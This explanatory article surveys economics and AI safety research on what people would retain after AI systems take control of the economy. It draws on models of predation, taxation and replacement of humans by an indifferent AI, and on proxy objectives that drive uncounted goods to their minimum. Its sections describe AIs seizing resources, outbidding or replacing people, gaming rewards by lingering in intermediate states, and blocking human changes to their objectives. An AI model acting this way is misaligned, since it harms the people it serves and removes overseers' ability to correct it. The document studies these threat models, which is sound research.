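# Human welfare after AIs control the economy: what partly aligned AIs and coalitions of AIs would leave to people

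## Economic control, human welfare and human share

Human welfare after an AI takeover of the economy is a topic in AI safety research, economics and philosophy. It covers how people would live, and how much of the economy would serve them, once AI systems made most decisions about production and investment. In an AI takeover, AIs gain control that humans cannot take back, whether they seize it by force or are gradually given it. What happens to people then depends largely on alignment, the degree to which an AI's goals match what people want. The best-known scenarios involve a fully misaligned AI, whose goals give human welfare no weight. But an AI might give human welfare some weight, and in a world with many AIs, some might do so while others do not. These cases are harder to think about, partly because "control of the economy" and "doing well" each cover several things that can occur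 without one another.

### Work, decisions and ownership

A prediction that AIs will control the economy may mean that they will do the work, make the decisions or own the assets. A shopkeeper does all three, but large companies divide these roles among employees, managers and shareholders, and AIs could take over one role while people keep the others. For example, robots can do the production work in a factory that people still manage and own. At a delivery company, software can make many of the decisions by assigning every route and shift, while human drivers still do nearly all the work.

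Suppose a battery maker is run entirely by AIs, which design the cells, operate the plants, pick the suppliers and decide where to build next. A pension fund owns all the shares, so people legally own the whole firm. If the firm earns $100 million in a year, and the AI managers pay out $5 million and put $95 million into new plants, it is unclear whether the $95 million went to people or to the AIs.

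That depends on whether the fund's trustees can change the payout, which the firm's books do not show. If they could have had the money but left it in the firm because they want larger pensions later, then people chose the investment. All $100 million then falls within the human share, which is the fraction of output that goes to human consumption or to uses humans choose. But the trustees may be unable to change the payout, either because they cannot follow the accounts or because every replacement management on offer is another AI with the same policy. In that case the AIs hold economic control, meaning the power to decide what an economy produces, invests and consumes, whoever has the legal title. The human share of the profit is then 5%, although the fund still owns 100% of the firm.

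*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which gives a usable test for telling the two situations apart. If the trustees ask for a $50 million dividend and get it every year, they control the dividend, though they may have no idea which mine the lithium comes from and so no control over that. The paper stresses that control is always relative to a level and to a holder, and that losing it at a lower level need not mean losing it at a higher one. A retiree who cannot influence the trustees, for example, has less control than they do. People can also lose control without any AI gaining it, if there is enough disruption.

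Small versions of the AI-run firm already exist. In November 2026 Skyfall AI, a San Francisco company, announced that its AI system, Steve, was running three businesses it had bought. The early results were mixed. Stanciuc (2026), in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*, reported that monthly revenue had grown 127.7% at one business but was still 3% below its level at purchase at another. A good deal of the work and daily management has passed to an AI, but a human owner still sets the overall direction.

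The law may soon allow more such arrangements. *No Human at the Helm* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Delaware is drafting a legal form, the Artificial Intelligence Company, in which AI agents could manage day-to-day business. *This US state wants to let AI set up and run* (Cawley, 2026) sums up the proposal as an entire business that needs only one human.

Ownership is harder for an AI to acquire. US law does not recognise AI systems as legal persons, and four states (Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee) have passed statutes to keep it that way. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) points out that those statutes leave open whether non-persons can run a corporation. A corporation is a legal person, so it can own assets while AIs make its decisions. A ban on AI ownership therefore does little to keep economic control in human hands. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit,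 Douglas and colleagues, 2025) also allows that some AI systems might in effect own themselves, regardless of who holds formal title.

### Welfare, share and influence

Human welfare is how well people live. The human share is a fraction of output, so it can be large even in a poor economy. In medieval times the human share was 100%, because there were no AIs to take any of the output, but most people lived badly. The share is still close to 100% today. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of US GDP, by the figure Kulveit and colleagues use, and people choose nearly all of the investment and public spending that makes up the rest.

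Influence, as distinct from welfare and share, is people's power over the future direction of the economy and of civilisation more broadly. If AIs devoted 80% of output to human comfort but ignored every human request to change the arrangement, the human share would be large and welfare might be very high, but people would have no influence.

Human welfare can rise even while the human share of the economy falls. Suppose output grows 30% a year while the human share, starting from 100%, shrinks by a tenth each year. Human consumption is output multiplied by the human share, so it grows by a factor of 1.30 × 0.90 = 1.17, or 17% a year. No large economy has sustained growth anywhere near 30%, and reaching it would probably take transformative AI (AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people).

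| Year | Output (start = 1) | Human share | Human consumption (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| 10 | 14 | 35% | 4.8 |
| 25 | 706 | 7.2% | 51 |
| 50 | 498,000 | 0.5% | 2,570 |

We can infer very little about human welfare from a falling human share of the economy unless we also know the growth rate. If the economy grows by 30% a year while the human share starts at 100% and shrinks by 10% a year, then after fifty years people consume about 2,570 times as much as at the start, even though 99.5% of the economy serves something else. At that growth rate, human consumption would fall only if the human share shrank by more than 23% a year. With growth at 3%, the same 10% annual loss of share would cut human consumption by more than 7% a year.

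The sum treats output as a single good, but people need land, energy and food in particular. A 2,570-fold gain in some overall index would help them little if the gain consisted of entertainment while AIs bid up farmland to more than people could afford. Kulveit and colleagues make roughly this distinction between relative and absolute disempowerment. Under relative disempowerment, people keep substantial wealth and purchasing power, perhaps from capital they own or from public transfers, but lose economic influence as AIs command a growing part of the economy. GDP figures might look excellent throughout. Under absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is rich by its own measures. AIs may outbid them for scarce resources, or markets may stop maintaining the supply chains that human survival depends on. Some things, such as virtual worlds and pleasant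 drugs, could stay abundant even then.

The line between the two is less clear than the names suggest. Kulveit and colleagues also count as absolute disempowerment a world in which people cannot take any meaningful part in economic decisions. They compare people in that world to cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems they neither understand nor influence. But these people would still have the means of living, even though they had lost all influence. It is clearer to reserve "absolute" for the loss of the means of living and to treat a total loss of influence as a separate condition, possible at any level of comfort.

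*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) allows for this. It defines permanent disempowerment as the lasting loss of meaningful influence over civilisation's course, together with any realistic means of restoring it, and notes that this could coexist with survival and material prosperity. It adds that delegation alone is not disempowerment. People who let AIs run things but can still overrule them, replace them or change the rules have not permanently lost their influence. The trustees in the battery example are in that position as long as their dividend requests work.

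### When AI power costs people theirs

Bales (2024) argues in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that AIs could gain power without people losing it, because "power" has two meanings. Power over someone is the ability to get them to do what they otherwise would not do, while power to do things is the capacity for a broad range of action. Someone always loses when another gains illegitimate power over them, but one party can gain power to do things without anyone losing. For example, a researcher who develops a cure for cancer becomes rich, and the patients become more capable too.

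The usual reason for expecting AIs to seek power is that money, technology and other resources help with almost any goal. This reason concerns the power to do things, so the short argument from powerful AIs to powerless humans relies on an ambiguity in the word "power" and fails as it stands. A longer argument needs an account of which human losses would follow and how, and Bales distinguishes three. Domination is subjection to illegitimate power. Incapacitation is the loss of the ability to build a decent life, with food, shelter and social ties. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the shape of civilisation. Incapacitation is plainly a matter of welfare, but a person could be dominated or disenfranchised and still live in comfort.

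These losses could come about if AIs seek power over people, to use their labour or to stop them interfering. Bales thinks this would require fairly specific conditions. The AIs must be strong enough to overpower humanity, yet weak enough that they still have a use for human labour or a reason to fear human resistance, a range that Bales calls the Goldilocks zone. Force must also serve them better than trade, but an AI that wants human labour could pay for it, and war is expensive even for the winner.

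The other way is through resources, and it does not need a Goldilocks zone. AIs whose goals require land, energy and factories may take what people live on, even if they need nothing from people. How much they take depends on how ambitious their goals are. In Bales's example, a stock-trading system needs few resources to advise on one trade within the next minute, but could use nearly everything if its goal is to make as much money as possible, with no limit on time or method. Even systems with modest goals could strip an area of resources if there were enough of them, each taking a little.

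Bales mostly assumes that AIs have no concern for human flourishing, but drops this assumption for one case, in which people keep most of Earth's resources while AIs take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation across it. This might happen because the AIs have some minimal concern for people, or because people have weapons that make Earth not worth seizing. The human share of the galaxy would be close to zero, but human life on Earth might go very well. Bales calls this disenfranchisement, since people have no say in the overall course of events, but leaves open whether it counts as disempowerment.

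Bales considers the case for radical disempowerment fairly strong if AIs are vastly more capable than people, have far-reaching goals and seek power without limit. But Bales finds the existing arguments for those premises speculative and regards how likely the worst outcomes are as unsettled.

### Partial and coalitional alignment

An AI is partially aligned if its goals include human welfare, but incompletely, weakly, for some people only, or for a limited time. The phrase thus covers four rather different conditions:

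- The objective may be incomplete. An AI maximises measured income and lifespan, and people end up rich, long-lived and without any privacy.
- The weight on humans may be small. An AI spends a thousandth of its resources on people and the rest on projects of its own.
- The loyalty may extend only to some people. An AI serves the citizens of one country faithfully and gives no thought to anyone else.
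- The alignment may not last. An AI sends half its output to people, revises its principles a little every year, and after thirty years sends nothing.

Writers do not always say which kind of partial alignment they mean. *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (2025), for instance, sorts agents into fully aligned, partially aligned and unaligned, and its example of a partially aligned agent is one that maximises environmental or economic factors. That agent has an incomplete objective, which has little in common with giving people a small weight. An AI with an incomplete objective might devote the whole economy to people and still make them miserable, while one that gives people a tiny weight but understands them perfectly might keep them very well on a small fraction of output. Under selective loyalty, averages are misleading because human welfare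 and the human share can both be high in total but zero for most people. An AI can also have more than one of these defects.

An AI is human-favourable if it will spend its own resources on human welfare. A population of AIs has coalitional alignment when some members are human-favourable and act together, while others don't favour humans. Bales suggests in a note that AIs that respect human flourishing might build safeguards for humanity that bind the AIs that don't.

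Inspecting a single AI could not establish whether this condition holds, because the condition depends on the whole population of AIs. Suppose exact copies of one human-favourable AI exist in two worlds. In the first, AIs like it own half of all resources and can recognise and trust each other. In the second, it is alone. The AI has the same goals in both worlds, but people's prospects differ because they depend on how many such AIs there are, what they own, whether they can coordinate and what the other AIs can do to them.

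An average of the AIs' goals would also miss this. Suppose that every AI in one population gives humans a weight of 30%, while in a second population, 30% of the AIs care only about humans and the other 70% do not care about them at all. The average is the same in both, but the majority in the second population has no reason of its own to leave people anything, and the outcome depends on how the two groups deal with each other.

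Economists have recently begun to treat alignment as a property of a group of AIs. Chassang (2026), in *Interactive Alignment*, asks whether a group can stay aligned even if individual members drift. In the paper's imagined economy, AIs do all the producing and choose how much output to send to humans and how much to spend on expansion. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, consider a population that mixes aligned AIs, which give up some resources to help people, with self-directed AIs, which spend everything on their own replication. They ask separately whether helpful behaviour emerges, whether it persists, and whether there is enough of it for people to survive.

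Conversely, *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that "alignment does not compose", meaning that agents that are each aligned may still form a collective that is not. The experimental evidence is weaker than this claim suggests. The paper concedes that the studies it draws on use different notions of alignment, and that none of them established that the agents were perfectly aligned before they began to interact.

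### Abrupt or gradual, one power or several

People usually picture a takeover as a coup, but some accounts describe a slower process. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes a decisive view, in which catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, from an accumulative view, in which smaller disruptions weaken economic and political systems until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse. Gradual disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, is also slow but doesn't require a collapse. People lose influence as AIs replace them step by step, and someone may have chosen each step. Definitions of "takeover" also vary. Bales reserves the term for cases in which AIs actively seize power, while the broader sense includes a handover that nobody resisted, as long as people cannot reverse it.

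The human share may also depend on how many agents hold control after it passes to AIs. Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent threats to its own supremacy and to control major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. Control of those two features would also determine the human share. In a multipolar world, several powers compete and none can dictate to the rest. People might then ally with some AIs against others, as Bales notes, an option they would not have under a singleton.

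Bostrom counts a democratic world republic as a singleton, and allows that a singleton could contain a great variety of independent agents with goals of their own. It could form gradually and without conquest, if all the advanced agents came to hold the same basic values, or if a self-enforcing moral code spread until everyone found it prudent to comply. The code might, for example, tell agents to give preferential treatment to others who follow it. If a coalition of human-favourable AIs established such a code, with a provision for people written into it, a multipolar world would become a singleton without any one AI defeating the others.

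## What AIs with no concern for humans would leave them

A fully misaligned AI gives human welfare no weight, so it would leave people something only for other reasons. Most writers on AI risk expect it to leave nothing, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more land, energy and metal. Some economists doubt that this follows. A tax collector may care no more about a farmer than a bandit does, but the farmer lives much better under the tax collector, who will return next year and wants another harvest. What an indifferent AI would leave people similarly depends on how much it gains from their being alive and working, and on what it could do with their resources if they were gone.

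### Trade, theft and taxation

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, imagines a superintelligent AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It needs zinc, which people own, and can either buy it or steal it. Thompson first assumes that human governments can still punish theft, then removes people's protections one at a time.

If governments can still punish the AI, it gains most from unpunished theft, gains less from buying, and loses if people retaliate. People will retaliate only if doing so costs them less than the theft. If the stolen zinc was worth 50 to them and getting it back costs 20, their threat to retaliate is credible, so the AI buys the zinc. If getting it back costs 80, the AI steals it. An AI with no concern for people would therefore obey the law for much the same reasons as an unscrupulous company, and it would get away with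 thefts too small to be worth pursuing.

Thompson next supposes that the AI is too strong for any government to punish but has equally strong rivals in neighbouring territory. People can move part of their mining there. If the local AI takes everything, they leave for good and its income drops, so a patient AI takes only part of what they produce to keep them there. Cities and countries compete for taxpayers in a similar way. But moving only helps if the rival takes less than the local AI. Thompson assumes that it does, perhaps because it needs less zinc or is more benevolent. Moving wouldn't help if the rival wanted just as much or if the rivals colluded.

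The next case is a single AI that people can neither punish nor escape. Thompson draws on the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a secure autocrat has an interest in his country's prosperity because a richer country yields more tax. The AI can take everything at once, for a gain of S, or it can tax people, which brings in a smaller amount T every year and leaves them enough to keep producing. If it takes everything, people have little means or reason to produce afterwards, and it can get only s a year from them, which is less than T.

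The choice depends on the AI's discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the value today of one unit of zinc a year from now. A patient AI has a δ close to 1. The two plans are worth:

- Taxing every year: T + δT + δ²T + … = T / (1 − δ)
- Taking everything in the first year: S + δs / (1 − δ)

Multiplying both by (1 − δ) shows that taxing is at least as good when T ≥ (1 − δ)S + δs, which rearranges to

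δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

The right-hand side is the extra zinc the AI gets this year by taking everything. The left-hand side is the output it loses as a result, discounted by a year. With S = 100, T = 20 and s = 5, the condition is 95δ ≥ 80, so δ must be at least about 0.84. At δ = 0.9, taxing is worth 200 and taking everything is worth 145. At δ = 0.8, taxing is worth 100 and taking everything is worth 120, so the AI takes everything.

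Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient enough, since software has no natural lifespan and most of its existence lies in the future. But δ also depends on what the AI could do with the zinc now. A δ of 0.84 corresponds to a return of about 19% a year. If the AI can invest seized resources in an economy growing at 30% a year, a unit next year is worth 1/1.30, or about 0.77, of a unit today, however long the AI expects to live. With the figures above, it would take everything unless the human output it could tax was growing by at least about 9.5% a year. Rapid growth can make a falling human share harmless, but it also weakens an indifferent AI's reason to let people keep producing.

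If the AI taxed people, it would let them keep whatever made them most useful to it, which could be a fair amount. Thompson suggests that the AI might bind itself to a fixed tax schedule or a cap on its share, so that people would dare to invest and there would be more to tax. Thompson argues that even under slavery, a patient owner would supply food, healthcare and education if these raised output, and would avoid torture that lowered it. By the same reasoning, the AI would have no reason to support people whose upkeep does not raise output, such as those too old or too ill to work, unless neglecting them would discourage everyone else.

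In Thompson's final case, the AI meets people only once and has no stake in what they produce later. It would take any surplus, so people produce only enough to live on. Robbing them is then not worth the effort, and the AI would rather ignore them. It can do better still by paying in advance for zinc that people then mine and deliver. If a trade is worth 10 to the AI on delivery and ignoring people is worth 8, the AI will pay in advance if it values the delayed delivery at 80% or more of an immediate one.

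Thompson adapts this case from a model of trade with bandits in precolonial west central Africa, and treats it as the bleakest. Yet the people in it collect the full gains from trade, which they never do under the taxing monopolist. This outcome depends on the AI being unable to take back what it pays in advance. A superintelligence could presumably take back machines or gold, so it would have to pay in something people use up at once. People would also have to keep withholding their labour from an AI strong enough to force them to work.

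### Whether human output is worth having

Thompson concludes that full predation happens only if enforcement, exit and patience all fail at once. This conclusion holds only if people produce something the AI wants and cannot get more efficiently without them. Thompson defends this premise in a footnote by appealing to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain from trade when each specialises in what it can produce while giving up the least of other goods.

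Suppose that in an hour an AI can make 1,000 circuit boards or 100 loaves of bread, while a person can make one board or one loaf. The AI is better at both, but it gives up ten boards for each loaf it makes, while the person gives up only one. If the AI trades the person five boards for each loaf, both gain. In Thompson's version, the AI's processing power is better used for interstellar engineering, so it leaves the zinc to people.

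This argument treats the AI's time as scarce. If the number of AIs is fixed, an AI that spends an hour baking has one less hour to make circuit boards. But if the AI can build another machine to do the baking, an extra loaf requires only the materials and power for that machine, and the AI will buy bread from people only if they charge less than those would cost. People also occupy land and use energy that could support more machines.

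Thompson's monopolist can trade, tax or steal, but it cannot replace people. If it could, and their land and energy then yielded R a year, replacement would be worth S + δR / (1 − δ), because the AI would still take S at the start. Taxing is worth T + δT / (1 − δ). Since S is larger than T, replacement is worth more whenever R is at least T, however patient the AI is. With S = 100, T = R = 20 and δ = 0.9, replacement is worth 280 and taxing 200. If R is 15 instead, the AI prefers taxing only when δ is above about 0.94.

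Replacing people would also cost something, which changes the role of patience. The table uses the same S, T and s as before, but assumes that replacement costs 180 at the start and yields 25 a year afterwards.

| Discount factor δ | Value of taxing people | Value of taking everything | Value of replacing people | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 100 | 120 | 20 | Takes everything |
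| 0.90 | 200 | 145 | 145 | Taxes |
| 0.97 | 667 | 262 | 728 | Replaces people |

An impatient AI robs people, while a very patient one replaces them because it has enough years ahead to recover the cost. In this example, people are safe only while δ is between about 0.84 and 0.95. A long horizon protects people in Thompson's model, but here it would put them at risk. Their position would also tend to worsen over time, because every improvement in machines raises R, while T rises only as people become more productive.

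Thompson considers an AI that needs nothing from people. It would have little reason to steal from them, but might still harm them through side effects such as pollution. Drawing on the economist Ronald Coase, Thompson answers that people could pay the AI to limit the damage, and that the worse the damage, the more reason they would have to find a way to pay.

People with a strong reason to pay the AI to stop polluting might still have nothing to offer it. This AI has no use for human labour. It could take any land or energy it wanted, and whatever it didn't want would not work as payment. Money would be worth only what it could buy from an economy the AI already ran. The Joint Vienna Institute's *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI* (2024) lists original art and historical artefacts among the things that stay scarce after machines match human abilities, but an AI that wants paperclips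 would have no use for them. People could still promise not to sabotage its factories, and that promise would be worth something for as long as they could do serious damage. Even then, nothing would stop the AI from accepting payment and continuing to pollute.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) describes how humanity could lose its trade leverage without any single superintelligence. In this scenario, companies run by AIs take over finance and manufacturing, then mining, oil and forestry. Humanity loses its leverage if some combination of these companies can sustain and expand an economy with no people in it. Critch and Krueger argue that the side effects would probably be dangerous. People need clean water, complex food and certain ranges of temperature, air pressure and radiation, while machines already work under the ocean and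 on Mars. Most possible states of the Earth would kill us, so an economy that changes the planet without regard to people is likely to reach one of them eventually. The argument is fairly convincing about the direction of the risk, but Critch and Krueger do not estimate how quickly the harm would occur or how much effort would be enough to keep the planet habitable.

### Why an AI might not seize power

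*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2017) argues that an indifferent AI would never acquire the power to take people's property by force. The paper begins with a jungle economy, in which the stronger party can take what the weaker one has. In such an economy, an AI that is stronger than every human and always wants more paperclips would end up with everything. But the AI starts out weak and has to use resources to become stronger. It will keep doing so as long as each increase in strength brings in more resources than it uses.

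Gans also assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other, specialised AIs, and that to gain power it needs an AI that specialises in gaining power. Such a specialist would soon be stronger than the paperclip maker and would spend everything on becoming stronger still, leaving the paperclip maker with no resources and no paperclips. The paperclip maker foresees this, so it never switches the specialist on. It has the same problem controlling its successors that people have controlling AIs. It can safely build research AIs, which have no power to take anything, and it gets its resources through voluntary trade.

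The result depends heavily on the first assumption. Gans says that if an AI could improve itself directly while keeping its original goals, conquest would again be its best plan. Thompson considers the harder case, in which the superintelligence is strong enough to control any AIs it creates. Gans also warns, in VoxEU's *AI and the paperclip problem*, that a person might build an AI whose goal is power. The restraint of the paperclip-making AI would not protect people from an AI like that.

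Gans goes further and concludes that if AIs obtain resources only by trade, their existence cannot make people worse off. This conclusion is too strong. When a landlord sells a field to an AI company, both gain, but the tenant who grew food there may not be able to afford another field.

### Wages and the price of land

Suppose a hectare of wheat feeds ten people and rents for $400 a year. An AI company finds that it can earn $20,000 a year by covering the same hectare with solar panels for its data centres. Anyone who wants to keep growing wheat there must match the rent the company would pay, so the land needed to feed one person now costs up to $2,000 a year instead of $40. People who own land become rich and people who rent it may go hungry, even though nobody has broken a law or made a bad deal.

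Korinek and Stiglitz (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications*, model machine labour as a perfect substitute for human labour. Adding machines at first lowers wages, and the owners of capital gain exactly what existing workers lose. If factories and equipment can then multiply along with the machines, wages may recover fully, leaving workers no poorer than before even though labour's share of income goes to zero. If production also needs something in fixed supply, such as land, wages fall permanently and landowners collect the gains.

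Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, by Matthew Barnett, uses a standard production function with labour, capital and land to model how far wages would fall. If land earns 10% of income, and labour and capital both grow a thousandfold on the same amount of land, the wage falls by half. Doubling productivity would cancel that out, and AIs might do that quickly, so Barnett thinks wages could hold up or even rise for many years. But productivity can't grow forever. At just 1% a year, it would increase by a factor of about 10¹²⁹ in 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, adding machines on the same land lowers wages. Barnett guesses that wages have a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100.

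Comparative advantage guarantees that there is some wage at which hiring a person is worthwhile, but not that the person can live on it. If a machine costs $2 a day to run and does the work of ten people, no employer will pay a person more than 20 cents a day for the same work. In an economy with only human workers, wages cannot stay below the cost of food for long, because workers die and employers have to pay more for those who remain. Epoch AI points out that where machines can fill every vacancy, the floor on wages is instead the cost of a machine's upkeep.

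Low wages need not mean low welfare, as Barnett stresses, because people could live on dividends, government payments or charity. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make most people much better off even as wages collapse, because people will have other income. All three write for Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate jobs, so they have a stake in that forecast. More importantly, income from capital is only as secure as the owner's claim to the capital, and a fully misaligned AI strong enough to ignore that claim would have no reason of its own to honour it.

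Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, puts people and machines on the same footing. Each absorbs resources to maintain itself and multiply, and each supplies labour. People use food and housing, while machines use electricity and silicon. An economy can function with machines as its only consumers, because their upkeep and expansion create demand, so it is a mistake to think that AIs would need people as customers. As machines become more productive, human wages and human numbers head towards zero unless one of three conditions holds:

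- People own everything scarce, including the machines, and AIs have no property rights.
- AIs have no use for any of the scarce resources that go into human necessities.
- Human labour is essential to something that AIs cannot do without.

Human labour is unlikely to stay essential to an AI that can do every task better, and the AI would probably have its own uses for land and energy. People would therefore have to depend on ownership, living mainly on the rent from their property.

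People could lose ownership of resources even in a peaceful market. In *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, Korinek (2018) writes that AIs could accumulate resources legally, for example through greater productivity or patience, or outside the market, for example through superior intelligence or brute force. According to Korinek and Stiglitz, AIs would at first mostly want things of little interest to people, such as silicon, and everyone could gain from trade. Later, AIs would compete with people for land and energy. People would be tempted to sell their land because an AI could earn more from it and so offer a higher price, but each sale would leave less for later generations. The human population might then shrink without a famine, as more couples decided they could not afford the space and schooling they wanted for a child. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest a ban on selling certain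 land and energy rights to AIs, which would give people a kind of reservation.

### What happened to working horses

Horses have already been through something like this. *Horse and Mule Population In The USA* puts the number of horses and mules in the United States at over 25 million in 1920 and just over 3 million in 1960, a fall of about 5% a year. Tractors replaced them on farms over roughly the same period. Census figures in Southeast AgNet (2026) show 246,000 tractors in 1920 and about 4.69 million in 1954, by which time they outnumbered horses and mules.

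Before the tractor, farmers had the same kind of interest in their horses that Thompson expects a monopolist AI to have in people. A fed and healthy horse did more work, so a sensible farmer looked after it. But a tractor needed no hay, and the land used for hay could grow crops for sale. Farmers who planned far ahead had even more reason to replace their horses, because a tractor cost a lot at the start and paid off over years.

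The number of working horses in England peaked at 3.25 million in 1901, long after railways had taken over long-distance haulage. Horses still ploughed fields, pulled carts and worked in mines. By 1924 there were fewer than two million. The economic historian Gregory Clark, in a passage reproduced with The Geography of Transport Systems' *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900*, observes that there was always a wage at which every horse could have kept its job, but it was too low to pay for the horse's feed. Comparative advantage can therefore keep workers employable at a wage too low to live on. The horses' history also means that a long record of new machines creating work for people is weak evidence about the effects of a machine that can do everything people do.

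Some horses went on working beside tractors for decades. Olmstead and Rhode, in *Reshaping the Landscape*, treat the change as a decision about when to replace existing capital, and find that farmers switched much faster than historians had generally thought. A farmer with a healthy team might reasonably work it for a few more years even if a tractor would have been the better choice on a new farm. People may likewise keep some jobs well after AIs can do them more cheaply, but this would not prove that their labour will stay valuable. Their remaining work may also be marginal. By the 1950s, according to Csorba, in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, farmers used their remaining horses and mules mainly for light implements such as planters and cultivators.

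People have advantages that horses lacked. They can learn new trades, although that helps less against transformative AI, which does every trade better. They can also organise, and they own nearly all the land. These advantages could matter a great deal if people use them before AIs become too strong to resist.

The number of horses in America has since recovered, to about 10.3 million by one undated estimate. Few do farm work. People keep most of them because they enjoy riding them, racing them or having them around, but a fully misaligned AI would have no such fondness for people.

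## AIs whose picture of human welfare is incomplete

An AI could run a whole economy for people's benefit and still make their lives unbearable, much as a fond owner can lame a pony by putting it on grass that is too rich. This could happen because the AI works towards a proxy objective, a measurable goal that stands in for what people want but leaves something out or adds something. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) compares the problem to the story of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and starved when his food did.

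### Two goods, one of them uncounted

Suppose people need two goods, and their welfare is log C1 + log C2, where C1 and C2 are the amounts they get. Each doubling of a good adds the same amount to welfare, so an extra unit adds more when people have less of that good. There are 100 units of resources, and each makes one unit of either good. The best split is 50 of each. But the AI's objective counts only C1, so it keeps moving resources from C2 to C1.

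| C1 | C2 | AI's score (log C1) | Human welfare (log C1 + log C2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 3.91 | 7.82 |
| 90 | 10 | 4.50 | 6.80 |
| 99 | 1 | 4.60 | 4.60 |
| 99.99 | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.00 |
| 99.999999 | 0.000001 | 4.61 | −9.21 |

Human welfare falls without limit as C2 approaches zero, even though the human share is 100% in every row. Raising C1 from 99 units to 100 adds only 0.01 to the AI's score.

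If something stops the AI from cutting C2 below 10, welfare settles at 6.80. People would have the same welfare with 60 units split ideally, so the AI's mistake lowers welfare as much as losing 40% of the economy would. Without the floor, people would be better off with an AI that understood them perfectly but gave them only 1 of the 100 units, split evenly, than with one that gave them all 100 but let C2 fall below 0.0025.

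### When the harm has no limit

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general version of this result. In their model, people care about any number of attributes of the world and always prefer more of each, but the AI's objective covers only some of them. Resources are limited, so past some point the AI can raise one attribute only by lowering another.

Their first theorem is that if the AI settles on a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the AI could lower it and use the freed resources to increase an attribute it does count. This need not be a disaster, because the minimum may be tolerable, like the floor of 10 above.

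Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem states when the harm has no limit. There are two conditions:

- For any level of welfare, the achievable states that are at least that good form a compact set (one that is closed and bounded). Roughly, pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or bad.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.

When both conditions hold, an AI that pursues the incomplete objective will eventually push welfare below any fixed level, whichever attributes the designers include and whatever path the AI takes.

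The first condition fails if the two goods can fully replace each other. If welfare were C1 + C2, people with 100 units of C1 and no C2 would have lost nothing. An omission is therefore dangerous when nothing the AI counts can make up for what it leaves out, as when it counts entertainment but not oxygen.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also simulate a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but its objective includes only the first two. Overall welfare rises at first, then levels off and falls. The same happens if the objective includes any other pair. A good early record is therefore weak evidence that an objective is complete. The theorem doesn't establish when the decline will begin, though, and a weak AI might do more good than harm for a long time. *Consequentialist Objectives and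 Catastrophe* (2026) accordingly lists the paper among works on limiting how hard an AI can optimise.

Adding something to an objective can also do great harm. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an AI that should pass through an intermediate state to reach a valuable goal. The designers mistakenly reward it for each period it spends in that state, at a twentieth of the reward for reaching the goal. After reaching the goal, the AI must wait a long time for its next reward, so it collects more reward by staying in the intermediate state. Similarly, an AI pension manager that earned a little credit for each day it held people's savings might never pay them out.

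### Two remedies and what they require

The first remedy is to make the AI hold every omitted attribute at its current level, so that any gain in its objective is a gain in welfare. But the AI would have to avoid affecting many things that nobody has listed for it, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to remain hard.

The second is to keep changing the objective. This has no value in the worst case, where the AI wrecks something its objective omits for a trivial gain in something it includes, and the only safe course is to switch the AI off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the AI wastes nothing, and lowers an omitted attribute only to raise an included one. People can then tell it to work on whatever would currently add most to their welfare for the resources used. If they have 80 units of C1 and 20 of C2, they ask for more C2, and they stop the AI or give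 it a new objective as the amounts become equal.

Combining the remedies leads to the best achievable outcome in the model, but it requires the assumptions behind both. It also requires that the AI neither changes the world faster than people can react nor stops them from changing its objective. After an AI takeover, people can no longer enforce either condition. An economy growing at 30% a year would also double in under three years, leaving little time to notice what the objective had missed.

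### Why full automation means takeover

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider incomplete objectives in an economy that AIs already control. The term "p(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI will destroy humanity. In the April 2026 version of the paper, output Y depends on hardware X and software S:

Y = F(X, S), where X = F₁(K, L) and S = F₂(H, Ψ)

Hardware, which does the physical work, consists of machines and computers (K) and human physical labour (L). Software, which supplies the instructions, consists of human thinking (H) and digital programs (Ψ). Production needs both, but machines can replace human physical labour, and programs may be able to replace human thinking.

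If programs can replace all human thinking, output grows in proportion to K, because each new computer adds hardware and runs more programs. Output growth could then approach the historical growth rate of computing power, which Growiec and Prettner put at 20–30% a year. If some essential thinking still needs a person, output depends on how much people can do, and growth stays much slower.

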